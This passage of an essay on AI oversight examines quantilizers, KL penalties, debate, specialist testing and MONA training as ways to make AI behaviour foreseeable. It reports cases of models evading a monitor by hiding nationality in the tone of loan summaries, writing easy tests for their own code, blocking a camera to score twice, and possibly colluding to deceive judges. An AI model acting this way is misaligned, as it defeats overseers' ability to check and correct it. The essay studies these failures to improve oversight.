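A familiar character can also use unfamiliar means. A novelist's ambitious villain uses only methods the novelist knows or looks up. A model playing an ambitious character can draw on every specialty in its training data, so an overseer might correctly predict the ambition and have no idea how the model would act on it.

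Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. In one test, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which the user flips a coin to choose between a harmless dice problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads", the harmless option, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the base model typically gave heads and tails about equal chances. Later training had evidently shifted the model's predictions even for text outside the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues think that much more training of this kind could make the persona account less useful, though they did not notice this happening in 2025, when such training grew substantially.

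Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think the human-like surface is misleading. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that models have strange drives that coincide with helpfulness under ordinary conditions and diverge from it in others. One of their examples is Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walling Minecraft players into a small box to "protect" them. They think a model that plays a friendly assistant doesn't become one, just as a model that plays a grizzled sea captain doesn't become a sea captain. Bensinger similarly writes that you don't need to be a cloud to model clouds well.

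Some of the evidence fits both views. The supplement lists a chatbot's mention of a holiday with its ex-wife among signs of an alien psychology. Marks and colleagues cite a similar case, in which a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blazer and a red tie, as a sign that the network was simulating a person. People write about ex-wives and blazers, so the words are ordinary. But whichever view is right, a shop owner who had put a program in charge of a vending machine would hardly have expected it to describe what it was wearing.

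Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote about this dispute shortly before joining Anthropic, thinks that safe motives don't have to be especially human-like. He accepts that an AI with slightly wrong values could be disastrous if it pursued them without limit and nobody could correct it. But he wants developers to instead build a model that follows instructions and refuses options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. The model needs to refuse these options only in the situations it actually meets, and its reasons could be ones that no person would share.

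In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith drew a comparison with image classifiers. Someone can alter a picture of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus, a mistake no person would make, yet classifiers work well enough on most new pictures. He added that people alarmed by each strange incident should also take some comfort from the many times models behave well in new situations.

This seems right about safety, but it doesn't show that people can foresee what the model will do. Carlsmith says that less human-like motives make it harder for people to predict how those motives will apply in a new case. He also thinks that relying on such motives in AIs smarter than people would be extremely dangerous. When a questioner raised the effect of an intense search through possible options, he agreed it was a reason for concern. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty may agree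 about nearly every ordinary case but disagree sharply about the strangest option a long search can find.

### Choosing at random from the best options

A quantilizer is a proposed way to limit that kind of search. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, introduced it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the system starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they should achieve its goal, then picks at random from the top fraction f, measured by probability. When f is 100%, the system only imitates. As f shrinks towards zero, it becomes an optimiser that always takes the highest-ranked action a person might take.

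Write p(x) for the probability of action x under the base distribution and π(x) for its probability under the quantilizer. The actions in the best fraction have a total base probability of f. The quantilizer drops all the others and scales these up until they add to 1, so each gets π(x) = p(x)/f. A dropped action gets zero. One action may lie across the dividing line, and since only part of its probability counts, it gets at most p(x)/f. So in every case

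π(x) ≤ p(x)/f.

An event is a set of actions. Adding up the inequality over the set shows that no event becomes more than 1/f times as likely. If each action has a cost c(x) that is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(x) and adding over all actions gives

Σ π(x)c(x) ≤ (1/f) Σ p(x)c(x),

so the expected cost grows by a factor of 1/f at most. Suppose people cause some harm once in 10,000 attempts. A quantilizer with f = 1% then causes it at most once in 100, even if its goal is badly wrong and every harmful action ranks near the top.

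The protection weakens with repetition. If the harm has a 1% chance on each of 100 independent tasks, it has a 63% chance of happening at least once, compared with 1% for plain imitation over the same 100 tasks. Choosing each step of a plan separately is worse, because the increases in likelihood multiply. With f = 1%, three steps in a row can make a particular sequence a million times as likely as it would be under plain imitation. Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

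Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested quantilization in three simulated tasks where the stated reward differed from what the designer wanted. In one task, the designer wanted a simulated robot to hop along, but the reward was for leaning forward. The agent that maximised this reward fell over. A quantilizer that imitated the top 1% of human-controlled runs did substantially better than one that imitated all of them. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, though they beat the reward-maximising agent in all three. Carey also proved that quantilization's guarantee is useful when the stated reward overestimates how well an action will turn out, but that imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee when the reward underestimates it.

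MIRI says that the base distribution steers a quantilizer towards "safer and more predictable strategies". The inequality supports "safer" in the sense that it limits rare harms. It does not show that the strategies are more predictable to the overseer, because predictability depends on who is predicting and the inequality does not include the overseer's expectation, q.

Suppose the orchard owner asks a quantilizer for a remedy. Its base distribution is what beekeepers recommend, and it ranks remedies by cost, cheapest first. Newspaper is the cheapest and makes up 10% of the recommendations. With f = 10%, the quantilizer recommends newspaper every time. This is the most the bound allows, since newspaper has become ten times as likely, but the owner gets the 10-bit surprise every time instead of one time in ten.

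The theorem puts some limit on surprise, because surprisal is never negative and so counts as a cost. The owner's average surprisal under a quantilizer can be at most 1/f times the average under plain imitation, which makes the limit 20.9 bits here. But nothing limits the average under imitation, which depends on how much the owner knows about bees.

### What does the KL penalty penalise?

Developers more often keep a model near its starting point with a KL penalty. During training by reward, they do not simply maximise the average reward. They maximise

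average reward − λ D(π||p),

where p is now the base model's distribution, π is the distribution of the model in training and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An output that the new model favours and the base model thought unlikely makes the divergence larger. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that without the penalty, training pushes a language model towards a degenerate distribution. With it, the process amounts to updating the base model's beliefs in the light of the reward. When D is in bits, the best possible compromise makes π(x) proportional to p(x) × 2^(r(x)/λ), where r(x) is the reward for output x.

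Suppose the newspaper remedy earns 3λ more reward than either of the other two. Its weight is then multiplied by 2³, or 8, so the proportions for buying a queen, adding eggs and using newspaper change from 6 : 3 : 1 to 6 : 3 : 8. The newspaper remedy's share rises from 10% to 47%, and the penalty is only 0.65 bits. The next table compares four models that might advise the owner.

| How the model answers | Shares of queen, eggs and newspaper | Divergence from beekeepers (bits) | Owner's average surprisal (bits) |
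|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates beekeepers exactly | 60%, 30%, 10% | 0 | 2.09 |
| Gets extra reward for newspaper, with a KL penalty | 35%, 18%, 47% | 0.65 | 5.33 |
| Always says to buy a queen | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Always says to use newspaper | 0%, 0%, 100% | 3.32 | 9.97 |

The exact imitator has no penalty, because D(p||p) is zero, but its answers still surprise the owner by D(p||q), or 0.79 bits, more than they surprise a beekeeper who knows p. The model whose answer is always to buy a queen is further from human advice than the first two, but it is by far the easiest for the owner to foresee. Developers who wanted the owner to foresee the answers would have to penalise divergence from q. A model trained that way would mostly give people the answers they already expected, so it would not be much use to someone with a problem they can't solve.

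The KL penalty also protects less well against rare events than a quantilizer does. Divergence is an average, so a model can behave normally almost everywhere and concentrate all its divergence in one kind of action. A limit of 1 bit allows the probability of a harm to rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 11%. A quantilizer with f = 1% can diverge by up to 6.6 bits, yet it keeps the probability of the same harm to at most 1%, because its limit applies to each action separately.

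### Close to the predictor, far from the person

So far p has stood for what people really do. In practice, developers have only a network that learned to predict people, and its mistakes matter. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter have defended pure imitation as probably safe from extinction risk, but they and others also warn against relying on an imitator to restrain a model trained by reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that two distributions can both be close to a third in KL divergence and still be infinitely far from each other.

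Suppose an administrator would never delete a company's backups. A network learns to predict the administrator from a limited record and, because it cannot be certain, gives deletion a probability of 1 in 1,000. It is an excellent predictor by the measure used in training, with a divergence of about 0.001 bits. A second model copies the predictor exactly and incurs no penalty. This model deletes the backups about once in 1,000 occasions, which the administrator would never do, so its divergence from the administrator is infinite.

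The paper's main theorem shows how a model trained by reward could exploit this doubt. The theorem concerns an ideal predictor that treats every possible computer program as a candidate explanation of the trusted person's behaviour. Each extra bit of length halves a program's starting weight, and programs that predict the person's recorded behaviour well then gain weight at the expense of the others.

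Suppose something simple happens for the first time, such as the start of 2030. One program describes an administrator who stays careful forever. Another describes one who behaves identically until 2030 and then does whatever earns the most reward. Both programs fit any amount of pre-2030 data equally well, so that data can't distinguish them. If the second program is 20 bits longer, its weight stays at about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the first's.

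The same addition can be made to every other candidate program, so about a millionth of the predictor's total weight goes to programs that seek reward after 2030. The predictor therefore gives any later course of action at least about a millionth of the probability that a reward-seeker would give it. A model that starts seeking reward in 2030 diverges from the predictor by no more than about 20 bits in total, however long it runs. Over a million actions, that averages at most about 0.00002 bits per action.

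In general, the extra length depends on the number of bits needed to describe the reward, the new event and the level of reward to aim for, plus a small constant. More data helps only because simple events occur in it and are then no longer new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

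This result shows what a KL limit permits. Training might never find that policy, and no real network is an ideal predictor of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open base model. Mixtral played a student in a written conversation, and a second model, which started from Mixtral's predictions, learned to play the teacher. An automatic scorer rated how positive the student's replies sounded, and higher ratings earned the teacher more reward. A hard limit capped the teacher's total divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation at 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits).

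With the larger limit, the teacher learned to give empty replies. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and silence left room for many more replies. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once both sides had gone quiet, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With the smaller limit, the teacher shifted toward the same behavior with moderate success. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps giving empty replies. If they are right, the model stayed within 10 nats of the predictor but moved more than 10 nats away from what people write.

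When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the untrained teacher to the one with the larger limit 89% of the time, and judged the untrained teacher more complex or unpredictable 96% of the time. After three empty replies, anyone could predict a fourth. The researchers didn't ask people to forecast the result beforehand, but it would be strange to expect silence from a teacher rewarded for making its student cheerful. Training by reward made the behaviour simpler but probably no easier to foresee.

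The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a model can learn to do regularly what an imitator gave only a small probability. But silence was simple for reasons specific to silence, so the experiment didn't test whether the most rewarding policies are generally simple. Mixtral is also now old and fairly weak.

Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Their alternative imitator keeps a set of plausible explanations of the trusted person and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person would. A system kept close to the imitator is then guaranteed to be at least as close to the person. When the explanations give different probabilities, some probability is left over, and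 the system asks for help with that probability. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large model.

Even a perfect version would ask for help when the imitator was unsure what the trusted person would do, not when the overseer was about to be surprised.

### How many people could have seen it coming?

Closeness does guarantee that a minimum number of people have written about a tactic. If the tactic makes up a share t of the text in a niche, and no single person wrote more than a share s of that text, then at least t/s people have written about it. The newspaper remedy makes up 10% of beekeepers' recommendations, so if no beekeeper wrote more than 1% of them, at least ten beekeepers have recommended it.

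A quantilizer weakens this guarantee by a known amount. A tactic it uses with probability a must have had probability at least f × a in the base distribution. With f = 1%, a tactic that the quantilizer uses half the time made up at least 0.5% of the original text. If nobody wrote more than 0.1% of that text, at least five people wrote about the tactic.

This count works only if the base distribution is what people actually wrote. The silent teacher shows the danger of using a learned predictor instead, which gives some probability to things that nobody has done. Synthetic text in the corpus causes the same problem. The count also applies to only one tactic at a time. If a plan takes a step from each of five specialties, hundreds of people may know each step while nobody knows all five, as happened on a smaller scale with the unit distance proof.

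Where the count holds, it is useful, because any of the ten beekeepers could explain the newspaper to the orchard owner and might have mentioned it beforehand if asked. But until one of them tells the owner about it, the owner still gives the newspaper one chance in a thousand, however closely the model keeps to what beekeepers say.

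## What makes overseers less likely to be surprised?

The orchard owner could ask a beekeeper what the model is likely to recommend before asking the model. This is easy when it's obvious which specialty the model will draw on. When it isn't, an overseer can ask several specialists and average their expectations, which has smaller drawbacks than one might think.

### Averaging the expectations of specialists

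Suppose n experts each write down probabilities for what the model might do, and expert i gives output x the probability qᵢ(x). Their average is

q̄(x) = (q₁(x) + … + qₙ(x)) / n.

Since no probability is negative, the average is at least as large as any one expert's contribution to it, which is qᵢ(x)/n. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

log₂ (1/q̄(x)) ≤ log₂ (1/qᵢ(x)) + log₂ n.

Because this holds for every output and every expert, the pool's surprise at any output is at most log₂ n bits more than that of its least surprised member, and D(p||q̄) is at most log₂ n bits more than the divergence of the best expert.

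Suppose one specialist in a pool of 16 assigns a tactic a probability of 0.3 and the other 15 assign it almost zero. The average is about 0.019, or 5.7 bits of surprisal. The specialist alone would have had 1.7 bits, so pooling adds 4 bits, the most the bound allows. But an overseer who had given the tactic a one-in-a-million chance would have had 19.9 bits. Even a pool of a thousand people in which only one knows the tactic would give it a probability of 0.0003, or 11.7 bits.

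An average of 0.019 is still below the 5% line for counting an output as foreseen, because it combines one person who knew about the tactic with fifteen who didn't. An overseer who wants to prepare would do better to read all 16 lists, one of which includes the tactic at 30%. Unequal weights also help: if the overseer suspects that the beekeeper knows best and gives that forecast half the total weight, the tactic's probability rises to 0.15, or 2.7 bits of surprisal.

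If a single expert could have foreseen all of a long plan, pooling adds at most 4 bits of surprise in total, because the overseer can shift weight to that expert as the early steps come true. If each of five steps comes from a different specialty, the overseer has to start again with equal weights at each step, and the total surprise can be up to 20 bits higher than if the right specialist had forecast each one.

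All of this assumes that the pool includes the right specialist and that somebody asks about this case. If all 16 give a tactic a one-in-a-million chance, averaging their estimates doesn't raise it. Melanie Matchett Wood remarked that the mathematicians who together could have refuted the unit distance conjecture had no reason to meet until they had seen the answer. And if the owner asks a beekeeper only about swarming, the beekeeper will not bring up newspaper.

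### Specialists as testers

AI companies mostly use specialists to work with a model before release and judge what it produces. This tests whether experts can recognise a danger more than whether they would have predicted it. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a panel of experts in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity. They mostly worked with an earlier version with its safeguards removed, and rated from 0 to 4 how much it added to what a person could otherwise find out.

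The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0, meaning it was no better than a textbook or a simple web search. If Anthropic had asked only one chemist, it could have come away with either impression.

In a second exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. But the specialists noticed a trade-off that the model had not flagged, between several resistance genes acting on connected pathways.

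Similarly, Anthropic found across its testing that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, such as quantities wrong by a factor of ten and yields that were guesses, while others carried the errors into their plans. This is a good reason to use specialists, but it also means that a panel's success is weak evidence of how an ordinary user would fare.

Testing also shows only what the model does in the sessions. A tactic it uses in one session in ten has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 independent sessions. For a tactic it uses in one session in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it, and few laboratories could get that much of a virologist's time. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the tests of the next version and agrees with Anthropic that it had not crossed the company's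 higher threshold for biological risk. But he is not convinced that this way of testing would warn of a sudden jump in ability in advance.

### Asking a second model

A second language model trained on similar text may cover the same niches, and the owner can ask it the same question many times. If it imitates beekeepers and the owner asks 30 times, there is a 96% chance that at least one answer mentions newspaper. The owner can then read about it before the first model answers, and the similarity between the two models helps with this.

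Similarity between models stops helping when one has to judge whether the other is right, because both may make the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how alike models' mistakes are. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance, so high agreement alone is little evidence that they make the same mistakes. The paper's measure therefore divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

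Nine models then marked other models' written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble each other, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after adjusting for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

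Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. This is a correlation from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old, but other work is consistent with it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of tests and 60% in another, at least about twice the rate expected by chance.

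Forecasts of real events show the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the forecasters are equally accurate, averaging the three models removes only 15% of the error variance, while averaging three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 removes 53%. An overseer who consults three models therefore gets little more than one opinion, and a human specialist may add more than a fourth model would, even if the specialist is less accurate.

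### Can a model forecast its own behaviour?

A simpler approach is to ask the model what it will do. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on nine sets of behavioural tests, including tests of lying under pressure and misuse of tools. In one set, a model answers an exam question correctly, the user disputes the answer, and the researchers count how often the model abandons it in each academic subject. The model had to forecast those rates.

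The table gives the average correlation between forecast and behaviour, over 12 model versions from six developers.

| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given its results in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
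| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Other models' answers predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. This comparison slightly favours the other models, because their score of 0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which reduces noise. When Blandfort and Pawar compared single models, a model's answers fitted its own behaviour (0.27) only slightly better than they fitted other models' behaviour (0.25). The answers seem to reflect how AI assistants usually behave, with very little that is specific to each model.

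The models' answers were also biased in their own favor. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description put their own rate about 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general. Questions about agents in general produced answers that were less biased and at least as accurate, so they are the better choice for an overseer who does ask.

Measuring similar models worked best on average, but it fails where models differ. On one of the two evaluations based on τ²-bench, the benchmark with the airline loophole, other models' behaviour had a correlation of −0.09 with that of the model being forecast. All these forecasts were also about how often a known behaviour would occur, and an overseer can't ask for the rate of a tactic they have never heard of.

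### Letting models argue in front of a judge

If the overseer reads the model's advice before acting on it, help with recognising and verifying good advice may be more useful than help with foreseeing it. One source of such help is debate, in which two models argue about an answer and a less knowledgeable judge decides who is right. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and nobody replies. A debater is meant to point out what the judge would have missed. For example, a critic of the newspaper remedy could tell the orchard owner that it leaves one hive instead of two.

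Several early debate experiments used questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal review these studies in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) and note that debate could beat consultancy, but that its advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Much of the benefit apparently came from debaters finding the relevant evidence. This still helps an overseer who lacks a specialist's facts, but the orchard owner has no passage to check a claim about bees against.

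Elasky and colleagues tested debate without hidden information. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. In those three pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge did not reject many more correct ones.

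Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them. This is more a hypothesis than a rule, because it rests on only five pairings. Rebuttals added almost nothing, so one independent critique gives most of the benefit and costs less. In the earlier example, where one plan in a thousand is harmful and each harmful plan costs £100,000, catching 8 percentage points more of the harmful plans would be worth £8 per plan reviewed. That is far more than a short critique costs to generate, though nobody has shown that the gain carries over from puzzles to practical plans.

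Human judges also became more accurate, but from a low starting point. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life. In the debate experiment, each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy experiment it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

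Guessing would have given 50%, so judges who had read the debate were still wrong more than two times in five. They had started below 50%, partly because the study deliberately included many people with a mistaken belief about the subject, and some of the rise may be a drift back towards 50%. Weighted voting among several judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related point that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on that point rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant, so there is little evidence that the judges had learned the subject.

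Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The gap in ability between overseer and model also matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies it with games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. In their review, Elasky and colleagues report that, of the four games tested, debate gave the overseer the best chance of success at a given gap in skill, but that success rates fell in all four as the stronger model improved. One response is a chain of overseers, each only slightly weaker than the next model up. But if each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently, all ten steps in a chain of ten succeed only 35% of the time. The debates also assumed that the two debaters oppose each other, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* warns that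 advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Forbidding outcomes instead of methods

An overseer can also change the task so that fewer surprises matter, for example by forbidding an outcome instead of a particular method. A rule against an outcome, like the revised airline policy, covers even methods that its writer has never heard of. The orchard owner could tell the model to suggest nothing that leaves fewer hives than before, which would exclude the newspaper remedy even if the owner didn't know about it.

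The overseer still has to think of the outcome and be able to recognise it. An outcome rule also excludes good methods along with bad ones. For example, putting the bees in with a healthy colony may be best late in the season, when there is no time to raise a new queen and none for sale.

Nobody seems to have measured this drawback for outcome rules in general, but a rule covering most of a subject gives some idea of it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company released its Fable 5 model with a very broad filter on biology because developing a more precise one first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic later rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts to let harmless uses through. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that this cut the number of blocks by about 85%, while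 the filter went on blocking riskier work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic needed specialists to find out which blocks it could do without, so a broad rule postpones the need for expertise more than it removes it.

### Rewarding only steps that the overseer can follow

Training by reward can produce plans that no overseer would have thought of, because it reinforces any early step that leads to a high reward later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to prevent this. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary training adjusts the model's choice at step i to maximise

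rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. MONA drops all the later terms and maximises

rᵢ + aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on. A step that pays off for reasons the overseer can't see earns no approval, and the later payoff doesn't reinforce it.

For one test, Farquhar and colleagues built simulated loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A Gemini model first rewrote each application without the nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

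With ordinary training, the model learned to pass nationality through the tone of the summary. It called a Welsh teacher's finances sound, but for an English teacher with identical figures it stressed how little money was left over. Read alone, each reads like an ordinary loan summary, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this, and scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

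In the other two experiments, a model learned through ordinary training to write easy tests for its own computer code, and an agent in a simple grid world learned to block a camera to score twice. MONA prevented both behaviors. On the programming task, the MONA model earned less of the reward used in training, but its code did better on tests it had not written.

The approval has to be based on the overseer's judgment of a step, not on how the step turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model then made, the hidden use of nationality came back. MONA also does not prevent a single bad step that earns a high reward, such as writing code that contains the expected answers to the tests.

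MONA requires the overseer to recognise where each step leads, but not to foresee the step itself, so it mainly limits surprise about the combined effect of a series of steps. The model could even explain the newspaper to the orchard owner before the owner decides whether to approve, although Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations give the model more scope to win approval for a bad step.

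MONA makes surprises less likely by giving up plans that the overseer can't follow, including good ones. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way, and they advise against using MONA on the systems of the time. To see why, suppose that one in a hundred of the plans an overseer can't follow is harmful, and each of the others brings £1,000 more than the best plan the overseer can follow. Giving them all up is worthwhile only if a harmful plan costs more than £99,000. Bad advice about a beehive is unlikely to cost that much, but a mistake in running a power grid could.

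### Training for answers that people can check

A less restrictive approach lets the model find surprising answers but rewards it for presenting them in a form the overseer can verify. Elasky and colleagues describe 2024 work by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues, who set up a game in which a "prover" writes solutions and a smaller, weaker "verifier" evaluates them. Training the prover over several rounds to write solutions the verifier could evaluate made its reasoning easier to follow.

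As Elasky and colleagues point out, the game optimises for clear reasoning, not true conclusions, so a clear argument can still be wrong. It also has a drawback like MONA's, since a correct solution that the verifier can't follow gets no reward. The drawback is smaller, though, because the model may be able to reach the same solution by a longer, plainer route. Restricting a model to steps whose value people could see might have ruled out the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which nobody foresaw, whereas requiring a checkable answer would have allowed it.

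Checking covers only the properties someone thought of. Rewarding a model for code that passes its tests, for example, would give it no incentive to prevent forged log entries if no test checks for them.
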